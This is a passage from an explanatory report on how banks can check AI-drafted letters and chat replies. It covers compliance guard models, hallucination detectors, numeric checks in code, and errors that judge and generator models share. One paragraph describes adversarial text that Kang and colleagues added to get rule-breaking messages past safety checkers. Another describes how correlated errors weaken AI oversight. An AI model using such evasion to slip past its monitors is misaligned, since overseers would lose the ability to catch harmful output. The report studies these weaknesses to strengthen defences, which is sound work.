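FinGuard is well ahead of much larger general models on replies, which matter most to a bank, and nearly all of its improvement came from the first stage. Qwen3Guard is a general safety model that grades text as safe, controversial or unsafe. Controversial text counts as unsafe under its strict setting and safe under its loose one. Switching between the two settings changed its F1 on replies by 54 points, more than the gap between FinGuard and GPT-5.1.

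The scores on questions are less impressive than they look because nearly 73% of the questions are breaches. A checker that flags every question scores 84.4%, and only the full version of FinGuard scores higher.

FinGuard also had an advantage over GPT-5.1 because it was trained on examples from the same pipeline that produced the test. It had therefore learned what gets labelled a breach in that pipeline, while GPT-5.1 had only the written risk definitions. A bank might narrow the gap by giving a general model worked examples from its own rulebook, or by using a newer model, since GPT-5.1 is old by late-2026 standards.

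Breaches make up 30.9% of the benchmark's replies, far above any plausible rate in a bank's outgoing mail. If FinGuard's misses and false alarms there were equal in number, it would catch 85% of breaches and wrongly flag 6.5% of good replies. At those rates, its F1 would fall to about 34% if only 2% of drafts contained breaches.

The definition of a breach is a bigger problem for a bank. Under the experts' guidelines, a reply is unsafe if it offers methods or encouragement for breaking financial rules. The sample letter to the retired saver breaks the rules itself but doesn't help her break any, so an expert following those guidelines might well have labelled it safe. Her question was also innocent, and only 2.9% of the benchmark, about 30 pairs, combines an innocent question with a reply in breach. The headline score does not separate these pairs from the rest.

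### Rules the checker has not seen before

Banks change their rules, so a checker that knows only the old ones soon becomes outdated. Dou and colleagues claim that FinGuard can adapt to an institution's own policies from the policy documents alone. To test this, they repeated the reinforcement learning on ten documents from new sources, covering only violations of consumer rights. Three experts wrote 100 test questions based on the documents, and FinGuard's F1 on them rose from 68.4% to 93.6%.

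All 100 questions were breaches, however, so the checker could not raise a false alarm. Every flag was right by construction, precision was 100%, and F1 depended only on the catch rate:

catch rate = F1 ÷ (2 − F1)

The catch rate rose from 52% to 88%. That may be a real gain, but the checker may also have just become more likely to flag any question, and one that flagged every question would have scored 100%. To rule this out, the test needed to pair each rule-breaking question with a similar one that broke no rules, as Dou and colleagues had done in their main benchmark. The test also covered only questions, and a bank would have to retrain the checker whenever its policies changed.

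The alternative is to give the checker the rules along with the text, as in the judge prompt for the savings letter. In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025), from the University of Maryland and the US bank Capital One, trained a checker to work this way. Their test has 543 conversations between a customer and a company's chatbot. Each conversation has its own policy, and the checker has to decide whether the chatbot broke any of its rules. The policies have a median of 10 rules and a maximum of 91. Typical rules from the project forbid discounts or allow returns only for orders placed in the last 60 days.

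This test is much closer to a bank's task, and the scores are lower. The largest version of DynaGuard reached an F1 of 73.1%, compared with 70.1% for GPT-4o-mini, a small general model from 2024. Checkers trained to spot general harms did very badly. Meta's LlamaGuard 3 scored 13.1%, even though users can add their own categories.

A training experiment by Hoover and colleagues suggests why. Training a small model on publicly available safety data raised its score on their test only from 26.7% to 33.3%. The same amount of training on business policies instead raised it to 75.4%. Learning to recognise hate speech or instructions for violence evidently teaches a model little about business policies such as refund rules.

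DynaGuard's objections also helped a generator correct its work. Ministral-8B, a small model, followed 57.3% of the instructions in a standard test at first, and 63.8% after DynaGuard explained each violation and Ministral tried again. Feedback from three other checkers made no difference or made the result slightly worse. A bank that sends drafts back for rewriting therefore needs a checker that can explain faults as well as detect them.

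### How long the checker should think

A checker can give its verdict at once or write out its reasoning first, which takes longer. *ADAGUARD* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a Capital One project, trained a small model to do either. The model receives a message and a list of policies and returns a verdict on each policy. It can be set to write out its reasoning always, never, or, in automatic mode, only for the policies it predicts will be difficult to apply.

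To teach the model when reasoning is worthwhile, the training software ran the same case with and without it. The software gave the highest reward when reasoning corrected a wrong verdict, and the heaviest penalty for a wrong verdict when reasoning had changed it from a right one. By the end of training, reasoning corrected about 23% of the verdicts on which the model used it and turned about 17% from right to wrong. The net effect was positive, but a bank should not assume that a verdict is right because the model gives reasons for it.

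The table shows F1 on policies from categories that Kazemi Rad and colleagues excluded from AdaGuard's training, and the average time per check on four A100 processors.

| Checker | F1 | Seconds per check |
|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard, no reasoning | 86.6% | 2.64 |
| AdaGuard, automatic | 88.2% | 7.45 |
| AdaGuard, always reasoning | 88.2% | 11.55 |
| DynaGuard, no reasoning | 79.6% | 2.34 |
| DynaGuard, with reasoning | 79.4% | 6.73 |
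| Gemma 4 26B, a general model | 88.8% | 3.91 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, low effort | 86.7% | 8.12 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, high effort | 77.7% | 62.97 |

AdaGuard's automatic mode matches the accuracy of full reasoning in about two-thirds of the time. But Gemma 4, an open model from Google with no special training as a checker, was both faster and slightly more accurate than AdaGuard's automatic mode. AdaGuard's advantage is that it is smaller and needs much less memory. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard performed worse at higher effort settings, and took over a minute per check at the highest. A customer might wait three seconds for a chat reply but probably not a minute, though that delay would hardly matter for a letter.

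AdaGuard was built to check what users type, so these figures do not measure how well it would check a bank's drafts. A bank could put a draft where the user's message normally goes, but it would have to test how well that works itself. The policies also come from public safety datasets covering topics such as toxic language and attempts to trick chatbots, and models wrote both the policies and the labels.

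### Misses and false alarms in off-the-shelf checkers

*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 existing checkers in eight fields, including finance. It drew more than 1,000 rules from over 150 policy documents. For finance, these include FINRA's 2025 oversight report, a US Treasury review and guidance from the Alan Turing Institute. A model with few safety restrictions wrote messages that broke each rule, and a second prompt turned each message into a harmless one on the same topic.

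Because of this pairing, about half of the examples are breaches. The false alarm rate then follows from the two published figures:

false alarm rate = 2 × catch rate ÷ F1 − catch rate − 1

The last column below uses this formula. Its figures are approximate and cover the finance examples as a whole.

| Checker | F1 | Catch rate | Implied false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B (IBM) | 90.4% | 86.0% | 4% |
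| WildGuard (Allen Institute for AI) | 86.5% | 77.1% | 1% |
| LLM Guard, running on GPT-4o | 85.9% | 75.6% | Under 1% |
| LlamaGuard 2 (Meta) | 64.6% | 82.8% | 74% |
| Bedrock Guardrail (Amazon) | 64.1% | 53.0% | 12% |
| LlamaGuard 4 (Meta) | 58.5% | 60.6% | 47% |
| Azure Content Safety (Microsoft) | 0% | 0% | Not calculable |

LlamaGuard 2 and Bedrock have almost the same F1 score, but LlamaGuard 2 catches most breaches and flags about three-quarters of harmless messages, while Bedrock misses nearly half of the breaches. A bank that compared them on F1 alone would not see this difference. Kang and colleagues found that, overall, checkers missed breaches more often than they flagged harmless messages. On social media content, for example, the 19 checkers had an average precision of 70% and an average catch rate of 48%.

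Newer or larger versions were not reliably better. LlamaGuard 4 scored below LlamaGuard 2 on finance, and the 5B version of Granite Guardian scored below the 3B version. So a bank needs to repeat its own tests when a vendor replaces a model, even if the vendor calls the change an upgrade.

The finance examples are mostly about fraud, disinformation, insider trading and money laundering, so a good score on them is weak evidence that a checker can apply a firm's own rules. WildGuard, second in the table above, scored only 20.9% on the business policies that Hoover and colleagues wrote.

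Kang and colleagues also took messages that five of the best checkers had all caught and added text designed to fool the checkers. On the finance examples, the added text got 84% of the breaches past Granite Guardian 5B but 4% past WildGuard. A bank's own generator is unlikely to write such text unprompted, but a customer could type it into a chat and ask the chatbot to repeat it.

### Scoring the reasons for a verdict

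A checker can reach the right verdict for a bad reason, which is a problem for staff who rely on its explanation. In *Judging by the Rules*, a paper at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, Xu, Arodi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to give reasons that follow the law more closely. They used the modern slavery statements that Australian law requires large companies to publish. The model reads a sentence from a statement and decides whether it meets a legal requirement, such as showing that the company's main governing body approved the statement.

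Experts had already turned each of nine requirements into a few plain rules, most of them with examples of what counts. The model answers yes or no and explains its answer using these rules. A second model, the Compliance Alignment Judge, scores the explanation from 0 to 1 for accuracy, clarity, consistency, use of evidence, signs of self-checking and coverage of all relevant rules. Training rewarded the first model for correct answers, the right format and a high score from the judge.

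The small model's average F1 across the nine requirements was 63.9% when it trained with the judge's score and 55.9% when it trained without it. GPT-4o scored 61.7% with three worked examples in its prompt. The judge therefore seems to have improved the verdicts as well as the explanations, though an F1 of 64% is too low for unsupervised use.

The evidence on the explanations is weaker. The judge gave the trained model an average of 0.74 and GPT-4o 0.53, but the trained model had been trained to score well with that same judge. Xu and colleagues therefore showed 54 pairs of explanations to five volunteers without telling them which model wrote which. The trained model received 200 of the 270 votes. Only two of the volunteers had prior knowledge of modern slavery compliance, so the vote is better evidence of how clearly the explanations follow the rules than of whether they apply the law correctly.

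One error shows the risk of using such a score to release messages. The model accepted approval by the boards of three related companies as sufficient for a statement. The experts' label was no, because joint statements must meet further conditions. The judge identified this gap but still gave the explanation 0.5 because it was orderly and cited the rules. A bank would need to set its cut-off well above 0.5, or score the verdict and the quality of the explanation separately.

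### How thoroughly experts validated the tests

If a benchmark uses a judge model to mark answers, someone has to check the judge's marking. *EADC* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on 4,435 questions that conceal a compliance problem under Chinese or EU rules on AI. One question asks for help with using a candidate's previous salary to lower their score, which can hide discrimination. Each question has a list of points that a good answer should include and a list of things it must not recommend. A judge model compared more than 100,000 answers with these lists.

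The check on this judge covered 36 answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, its scores differed from a human evaluator's by 0.05 on average, and the correlation between the two was 0.82. With so few answers, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.66 to 0.90. The sample had three answers from each of 12 question types, too few to detect whether the judge does badly on one type.

More importantly, a legal expert wrote the 36 answers, according to the paper, so they probably differ in style and typical errors from the model answers that the judge later marked. In a separate comparison, three legal experts answered a sample of the questions and scored 100% for avoiding prohibited recommendations. If the 36 answers came from the same exercise, as seems likely, they contained no prohibited recommendations for the judge to find. The audit would then provide no evidence of how often the judge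 catches such recommendations, however well the scores agreed.

Other tests also had limited human review. Hoover and colleagues had people review 25 of their 543 test conversations. The reviewers always agreed with each other and matched the official label in 24 cases, but with so small a sample, the true rate of agreement with the labels could be as low as about 80%. For AdaGuard, one person reviewed 82 pieces of model-written reasoning. FinGuard's review was much better because experts covered the whole benchmark, although they started from the models' labels.

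Zhang and colleagues also tested models from 2026. GPT-5.5 scored 79.3% overall, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 72.9%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 39.3%, while the legal experts scored 72.8%. The experts lost marks by leaving out points on the official list, which is easy to do in a brief answer, so this is weak evidence that the best models understand compliance better than lawyers do. The results do suggest that the strongest general models are much better at noticing a hidden problem than the GPT-4o generation in the older tests. They don't show whether these models are equally good at checking someone else's draft, because the models were answering the questions themselves.

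### Easy and hard breaches

Checkers do best on rules with clear definitions. FinGuard's F1 was 96.3% on data security questions, 88.8% on consumer rights and 82.1% on corruption, where the verdict often depends on someone's intentions. In the modern slavery test, GPT-4o scored about 85% on whether a sentence shows board approval, but only about 50% on whether it describes how a company assesses the effectiveness of its actions. Companies usually state approval in standard wording but can describe an assessment in many ways.

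Hoover and colleagues designed some of their test cases around problems they expected to be difficult. Some require exact counting, such as a rule that the chatbot must transfer a customer who has asked for a representative four times. Others require the checker to connect facts from different points in the conversation. The general model they started from became less accurate as the policy grew from a single rule to more than 40.

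Kazemi Rad and colleagues sorted pairs of message and policy by difficulty, counting a pair as hard if several models tended to disagree about it. AdaGuard's F1 was 90.0% on easy pairs and 63.5% on hard ones. The official labels are probably also least reliable where models disagree, so some of the apparent errors on hard pairs may be mistakes in the labels.

One practical response is to split a long policy into single questions. Hoover and colleagues did this to label their training data, because general models judge best when they consider one rule at a time. A program can handle the counting. But false alarms add up, as they do with a second checker. Ten questions that each wrongly flag 1% of good drafts could together flag nearly 10%.

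### Suitability and the customer's file

The worst fault in the sample letter is that it recommends a share fund to someone who needs her money in two years. None of the checkers described so far could have caught this. FinGuard receives the reply, the question and a list of risk definitions, and DynaGuard receives a policy and a conversation. Neither receives the customer's record unless someone adds it to the text. FinGuard's 35 subcategories include misleading marketing and improper sales of wealth management products, but none covers advice that does not fit the customer.

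*ShiJianBench* (2026) comes closer. It tests AI investment advisers over long periods, and its judge uses information about the user. The judge first applies a pass-or-fail compliance test, which an adviser fails by guaranteeing returns, inventing product facts or urging unsuitable risks. It then scores how well the advice fits the user's risk profile, holdings, cash, goals and concerns as 0, 1 or 2. These scores measure the advisers, so a bank relying on such a judge would also need to know how often its suitability scores match those of a qualified person.

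A general model may not judge suitability well without careful instructions. *One Size Fits None* (2026) found that language models acting as investment advisers based their recommendations mainly on how much risk the client claimed to accept, and gave little weight to age, income, the need for ready cash or when the client would need the money. Web search helped only partly. A judge that weighed these factors the same way would approve the share fund for the retired saver if the saver had once ticked a box marked "adventurous".

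A bank could build a suitability test by adapting the method of innocent twins so that the customer's file changes and the draft stays the same. In one version the customer needs the money in two years. In another she needs it in fifteen, and everything else in her file supports investing in shares. A checker that gives both versions the same verdict is not using the file properly. Another version would leave her risk tolerance blank, which should stop the recommendation. The most revealing version would combine a high stated risk tolerance with a two-year deadline, because the models in *One Size Fits None* handled that conflict badly.

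## Tests of how well checkers find invented facts

A checker finds invented facts by comparing the draft with a source document. Language models still often add claims that the source doesn't support. Vectara, a company that sells a hallucination detector called HHEM, has language models summarise articles and uses HHEM to count the summaries with unsupported content. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had rates between 6.5% and 19.2%. HHEM makes mistakes, so the true rates could be higher or lower.

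### Checking a draft claim by claim

A groundedness check works best on small statements. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *FinGround*, built one for answers about company filings. Adapted to a bank's letter, it has four steps:

1. **Split.** A model breaks the draft into claims that can each be true or false alone, and sorts them by type, such as numbers, dates or references to regulations.
2. **Fetch.** For each claim, the software looks for the passage or table cell that bears on it.
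3. **Label.** A model marks the claim as supported, contradicted or absent, which means that the software found no relevant evidence.
4. **Combine.** The software turns the labels into one decision about the draft.

Researchers often combine the labels by reporting the share of claims that the source supports. This works for comparing text-generating models, but a letter with nine true claims and one false interest rate would score 90%. A bank should hold a draft if the source contradicts or omits even one claim.

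The sample letter to the retired saver contains five checkable claims:

| Claim | Evidence needed | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The Global Share Fund has always beaten cash | Yearly returns of the fund and of cash | Contradicted if the fund ever fell behind, absent if the software has no returns |
| Investments can fall in value | The fund's risk warning | Supported |
| The Reward Saver pays 4.6% a year | The account's terms | Supported |
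| That rate is guaranteed | The account's terms, which call it variable | Contradicted |
| She can open the account in the app | The account's opening instructions | Supported, if the software finds them |

The check catches "guaranteed" because the first step separated it from the 4.6%. The omitted penalty and the unsuitable recommendation get no label because neither is a factual claim in the letter. If the customer's file is one of the sources, the software could turn the recommendation into a claim that the fund suits someone who needs her money in two years. The file would be evidence against that claim. The instructions for the first step would have to include this conversion.

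Hobbs and Hinson, whose company sells GauntletScore, provide some evidence that splitting a text into parts helps. Their system sends several models questions about each part. In a set of news summaries, 57 contained something unsupported. The system caught 33 of them, while one of its models, reading each summary whole, caught 21. The system was right on 15 summaries that this model got wrong, and in eight of those the gain came from reading one sentence at a time. But it accepted only 71% of the supported claims in a set from Wikipedia, while the single model accepted 88%. When the system wrongly rejected a claim, the reason was often a fair paraphrase or a trivial missing detail.

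False alarms add up across claims, as they do across policy questions. A checker that wrongly flags 5% of good claims could flag about a third of good letters that contain eight claims.

The bank also has to decide what to do with a flagged claim. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compared deletion with two kinds of rewriting on 916 flagged answers. Deletion removed the most hallucinations but also the most content, and the usual scores do not penalise that loss. Deleting the savings sentence from the sample letter would remove the word "guaranteed", but also the only product that might suit the customer. Rewriting can add errors. Guo and colleagues found that their system introduced a new error into 4.1% of the claims it rewrote.

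### Asking the generator again

The other main method needs no documents. It asks the generator the same question several times and treats disagreement between the answers as a warning. SelfCheckGPT (2023) takes one main answer and several more at a higher randomness setting, then compares each sentence of the main answer with the other answers, as *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) describes. A sentence that the other answers contradict gets a high score for likely hallucination.

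Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2024, compares meanings so that a change of wording does not count as disagreement. The software puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. If p is the share of answers in a group, then:

semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

Suppose the bank asks its generator ten times what it costs to withdraw early from the Reward Saver. Four answers give a charge of 90 days' interest, three give 60 days' interest and three give no charge. The entropy of the answers is 1.09. It would be 2.30 if all ten differed and zero if all ten agreed.

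Semantic entropy works well when the generator is guessing, because its guesses tend to vary in meaning. An error that the generator repeats every time scores zero, the same as a correct answer that never varies. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the difference on trivia and science questions. They called an error self-consistent if 15 further answers all had the same meaning as the first. They used AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. A detector that rates answers at random scores 50%. Across four models, semantic entropy scored 82% to 92% on errors that varied and 36% to 54% on self-consistent ones.

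Scores can fall below 50% because some right answers vary a little, while these errors by definition do not, so the result partly follows from the definition. The frequency of these errors is more informative. Tan and colleagues found that as models grew larger, the errors that varied became much rarer, while the self-consistent ones stayed about as frequent or increased slightly. Better generators may therefore make fewer of the errors this method can catch.

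If a bank's generator reads last month's rate sheet, it will make a self-consistent error, giving last month's rate however often the bank asks. The method is also slow and expensive, since generating ten extra answers costs about ten times as much as generating one.

A second model can help, because models do not always repeat the same errors. On questions where one model made a self-consistent error, a larger model from another developer consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues trained a small classifier on the generator's internal signals, the numbers it computes while processing text. The classifier scored 75% to 86% on self-consistent errors, and 81% to 93% when signals from a second model were added.

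A bank that rents its generator usually can't see those signals. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) instead run the source, question and reply through a separate open model and train a simple classifier on that model's signals. This method works with any generator and scored 88% to 89% on a standard test called RAGTruth.

### From RAGTruth to the 2026 leaderboards

RAGTruth, a dataset from 2024, covers retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a document collection and passes the results to the model that writes the reply. It contains 17,790 replies by models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, which answer questions, summarise texts or describe data records. People marked every passage in the replies that conflicted with the source or had no basis in it.

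In the same year, MiniCheck showed that a small model could match GPT-4 at checking claims against a document. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) reports that the 7-billion-parameter version was trained on only about 35,000 examples, 21,000 of them written by a larger model. FaithBench then focused on summaries on which existing detectors disagreed. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports that a later judge, FaithJudge, came notably closer to human verdicts when it was given labelled hallucinations from other models' summaries of the same article. A bank could similarly show its judge past mistakes about the product in question.

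*SIRIN* (2026) compared small and larger checkers on RAGTruth. The table gives AUROC:

| Checker | Answers to questions | Summaries | Descriptions of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B after training for the task | 93.5% | 91.8% | 93.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, no special training | 88.8% | 82.0% | 86.8% |
| ModernBERT-large after training | 80.2% | 62.2% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, no special training | 76.1% | 64.2% | 79.0% |

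So a small trained model beat a capable general one, mostly because of its training. The trained model had an advantage if, as seems likely, it was trained on RAGTruth's own training examples. RAGTruth's replies also come from older models that few banks would now choose, and some of its human labels are wrong, as *LUMINA* (2025) found when it examined 40 of its own detector's apparent errors on RAGTruth.

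A broader test, LLM-AggreFact, combines RAGTruth with ten other collections and has 29,320 claims in its test set. Checkers are scored on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims they accept and the share of unsupported claims they catch. In November 2026, GauntletScore and the best single model, nimble-v4-max, both scored 79.5%, and a version of nimble about a third the size scored 77.8%. On a sample of about 3,000 claims, a general frontier model scored 79.6% and GauntletScore 80.0%, a difference too small to be meaningful. Large judges therefore have no clear advantage over smaller trained checkers on this test.

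These scores are all too low for a bank to rely on. GauntletScore caught 77% of unsupported claims and wrongly rejected 18% of supported ones. If one claim in 50 were unsupported, only about 8% of the claims it flagged would actually be unsupported. The average hides large differences between test sets. GauntletScore caught 91% of unsupported claims on RAGTruth, but on a collection of expert questions no leading checker got far above 60% balanced accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

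### Tests on financial conversations and filings

The closest published match to a bank's chat replies comes from Korea. Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *K-FinHallu*, a project by the university KAIST and KakaoBank, simulated conversations about official financial documents. They planted errors by changing a few words, for example a number or a technical term. People then reviewed every test conversation. The test has 808 samples, half with an error in the reply under examination, so the false alarm rate again follows from the other two figures:

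| Checker | F1 | Catch rate | Implied false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 83.9% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.9% | 79.5% | 8% |
| GPT-5 | 82.3% | 77.5% | 11% |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.2% | 61.4% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.4% | 95.8% | 88% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.5% | 53.3% | 9% |

The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better. Cho and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B to explain whether the documents could answer the question and then judge the reply. This raised its accuracy from 68.8% to 89.6% on a harder version of the test, which also required judging whether a refusal to answer was justified. GPT-5 scored 85.5% on that version, and Qwen3-8B trained on verdicts without explanations scored 82.2%.

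Two weaknesses would matter to a bank. Larger Qwen models were better than smaller ones at spotting wrong numbers but hardly better at spotting misused financial terms. The commercial models also tended to mark justified refusals as faults. Such a checker would reject a reply that correctly told the customer that the information was missing, and the generator might then make something up.

Guo and colleagues tested their checker on 1,200 answers about company finances, which three experts had labelled claim by claim. The checker, a small model trained on GPT-4o's verdicts, had an F1 of about 91%, compared with 95% for GPT-4o and 73% for SelfCheckGPT. It took about a third of a second per claim, compared with six seconds for GPT-4o. The test answers came from GPT-4o and an older OpenAI model. The checker's F1 fell to about 88% on answers from Llama and Claude models.

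The drop can be much larger when the documents change too. *FISCAL* (2025) trained a version of MiniCheck on synthetic financial claims, which raised its F1 on similar claims from 67.3% to 86.4%, close to GPT-4o's 90.4%. On two outside financial tests, the trained version scored 70.5% and 60.7%. It beat the original MiniCheck on both, but caught only 58% of the target cases in one and 47% in the other. A bank that buys a checker "trained for finance" will probably get results closer to those on the outside tests.

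Checkers also struggle with long documents. *PHANTOM* (Ji, Seyler and colleagues, 2025) used questions about US company filings and placed the relevant passage in progressively longer extracts, up to 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). General models had severe difficulty finding hallucinations in the long versions, though training on similar examples helped.

Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Binary Detection*, found a flaw in the PHANTOM test. Its hallucinated answers average 76.5 words and its correct ones 35.0, so a checker could do fairly well by flagging long answers without reading the filing. They wrote new errors of nine kinds and measured how often a judge model missed each kind. It missed 5% of invented regulatory requirements, 7% of wrong numbers and 11% of wrong dates, but 26% of unsupported inferences and 38% of reasoning errors. It also missed large departures from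 the correct answer more often than small edits, the opposite of what one would expect. Tests that plant only small edits may therefore overstate how well a checker works.

Chen and colleagues' improved detector was right on 95.6% of about 4,100 answers, up from 80.2% for the original. But about 89% of those answers were hallucinations, so a detector that flagged every answer would have been right about 89% of the time, more often than the original. The improved detector was also given the correct answer along with the question and the filing, and a bank that had the correct answer before sending a message could send that instead.

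### Evidence that is missing, old or misread

Most of these tests hand the checker the right document. In a working system, the search may never find the relevant page, or may return an old version. The generator may also have the right page and misread it. A checker that receives only the generator's passages can detect some of these failures:

| What went wrong | Can the checker detect it? | What else would |
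|---|---|---|
| The search missed the page and the generator made up the answer | Usually, because the claim is absent from the passages | A separate search |
| The search missed the page and the draft leaves the point out | No | A list of required disclosures |
| The page is out of date | No, because the draft matches it | Current product records |
| The generator misread the right page | Yes, unless the checker misreads it too | A different kind of checker |

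Chatbots in use commonly make up answers when the retrieved passages don't contain one. Cho and colleagues report that experts who inspected errors by a deployed Korean financial chatbot confirmed 224 hallucinations. In 65 of these, the retrieved passages did not contain the answer. A checker should label such claims "absent", but it can't tell whether they are false. A true statement about the bank's opening hours gets the same label if the search missed the page that lists them.

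A citation is little evidence that an answer is correct. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tested commercial question-answering systems and found that about 2% of answers were wrong. But 98% of one system's wrong answers cited sources, and all of another's came with retrieved passages. Usually the search had found related material that did not settle the question, and the generator had answered anyway.

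A checker that runs its own search for each claim can find some of the missing pages. Guo and colleagues' system does this for claims it cannot verify, and never treats missing evidence as support. In a trial with financial analysts, it still missed 27 hallucinations that the analysts noticed. Over half of these were calculated figures whose inputs were not in the retrieved text.

Out-of-date pages are worse, because the checker labels every claim that matches them as supported. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its own checker, which judges a reply only against the passages supplied. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a synthesis of more than 150 papers, attributes 7.4% of RAG failures to outdated documents. That figure pools many different systems, so it is only a rough guide, and a bank that often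 changes its savings rates could have a much bigger problem.

Groundedness checks are best suited to catching misreadings. *ToolHACE* (2026), a dataset of replies based on data that software has looked up, includes misreading as a separate category. In one example, the lookup returned the year 2022 and the reply gave 2023. A checker with the same data can detect the conflict. Changes in certainty are harder to catch. The checker in *Retromorphic Testing* sometimes treated a hedged source and a firmer restatement as equivalent. If an account's terms say that the bank "may" waive the withdrawal penalty and the letter says that it "will", such a checker could fail to flag the unsupported promise.

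Irrelevant evidence can also mislead a checker. In *FinReflectKG*, Kumar, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) built a test of 755 examples from company filings in which checkers also receive facts from a database. According to Chen and colleagues, adding irrelevant facts lowered most checkers' scores, by as much as 84% on one measure of accuracy. Retrieving more pages to avoid missing the right one can therefore make a checker less accurate.

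### Numbers, dates and fees

Many of the facts in a savings letter are rates, fees and dates that the bank already holds in a database. For these, ordinary code can do the comparison. A model first turns the sentence into fields, and the code then compares each field with the product record:

```
               PRODUCT        RATE    TYPE
Draft          Reward Saver   4.6%    guaranteed
Record today   Reward Saver   4.6%    variable
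Result         match          match   MISMATCH
```

Searching the source for the same number works much less well. GauntletScore includes a rule that compares the numbers in a claim with those in its source. On LLM-AggreFact, the rule caught 29 unsupported claims but wrongly rejected 107 supported ones. In *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*, Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026), who work for a software vendor, tested a more elaborate version on RAGTruth. Their code looked for exact and near matches and checked whether totals added up. Its AUROC was 64%, compared with about 84% for each of two judge models, and averaging its score with a judge's gave slightly worse results than using the judge alone.

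Those tests were hard for the code because many false statements contain no number. Text matching can also misjudge numbers. It can accept a wrong figure of 4.6% because the source gives 4.6% as last year's rate, or reject a correct "two years" because the source says "24 months". Comparing named fields avoids the first error, and converting units before the comparison avoids the second.

The advantage of code is greatest when the wrong value is close to the right one. Guo and colleagues' trained model caught only 71% of wrong values that were within 5% of the right one. A letter that gave a 4.6% rate as 4.4% would fall in that range. Code will always detect the difference if the model has picked out the right product and field.

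Code can also redo calculations. Guo and colleagues' system selects the formula behind a figure from a library of 47, finds the inputs in tables and recomputes the result. It achieved an F1 of about 90% on calculated claims. The system allows a difference of 0.5% for rounding, which is sensible for a profit margin but too loose for a letter to a customer. For example, a year's interest on £40,000 at 4.6% is £1,840, and the system would accept any figure within £9.20 of that. The bank should require an exact match for amounts it will pay or charge. It should also write a separate rule for phrases such as "about £1,800", because hedged wording like this caused about half of the system's false alarms.

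Code can use dates for checks that groundedness alone can't provide. It can compare the period when a rate applies with the day the letter goes out, and hold the letter if the rate has expired. It can also work out when a notice period ends.

A bank can go further and have the generator leave a labelled gap for each of these figures, which software then fills from the product record. This rules out copying errors, but the bank still has to check the words around each figure, since the generator could still write "guaranteed" next to a number that the software filled in. The accuracy of the product record also becomes more important. If someone enters the wrong rate there, every letter that quotes the rate will repeat the error, and code that compares the letters with the record will not detect it.

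## Experiments on errors that judge and generator share

Code can check an interest rate in a letter against a record, but finding most other faults requires a judge model. If the judge tends to make the same mistakes as the generator, it will pass many of the drafts that most need to be stopped.

There are three reasons why a judge and a generator might share an error, and switching to a judge from another developer does not help with all of them:

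| Cause | Example in a savings letter | Would another developer's judge help? |
|---|---|---|
| Both models lack the same knowledge | Both give an old limit for deposit protection, because most of the web pages they learned from predate the change | Only if it has learned the new limit |
| The judge favours familiar text | The judge passes a doubtful claim because the wording resembles its own | Probably |
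| Both models receive the same faulty material | The rate sheet is a month old, or the written policy leaves out a rule | No |

Most published experiments test shared knowledge or a preference for familiar text. Their questions and source texts are sound, so the results provide little evidence about what happens when a source text, such as a rate sheet, is wrong.

### How often models make the same mistake

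Kim and co-workers looked at pairs of models that had both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, and counted how often the two had picked the same wrong option. Leaving out the questions that both got right matters, because any two good models agree on most of those. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used the public results of two leaderboards:

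| | Helm | HuggingFace |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer when both err | 60% | 42% |
| Expected if models picked wrong options at random | 33% | 13% |

The headline figure of 60% comes from the smaller group of models. The 42% figure is a larger multiple of the chance rate, because most of the HuggingFace questions have ten options. The two results are fairly close, at 40% and 34%, when expressed as shares of the distance between chance and complete agreement.

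Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong options tempt models more than others, as they do people sitting an exam. Part of the agreement therefore comes from the questions, but some pairs of models are too alike for that to be the whole explanation. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions and gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two models are related. A bank that chose both for their different brand names would have had two almost identical checkers.

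In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, so voting often failed to select a correct answer that was available.

Kim and colleagues also estimated which features are associated with shared errors. On HuggingFace, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points to a pair's agreement on errors, and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. On Helm, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered much more. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on errors about 13.5 points more often than two average models. Buying the best model from each of two companies may therefore give a bank less variety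 than it expects.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a different measure:

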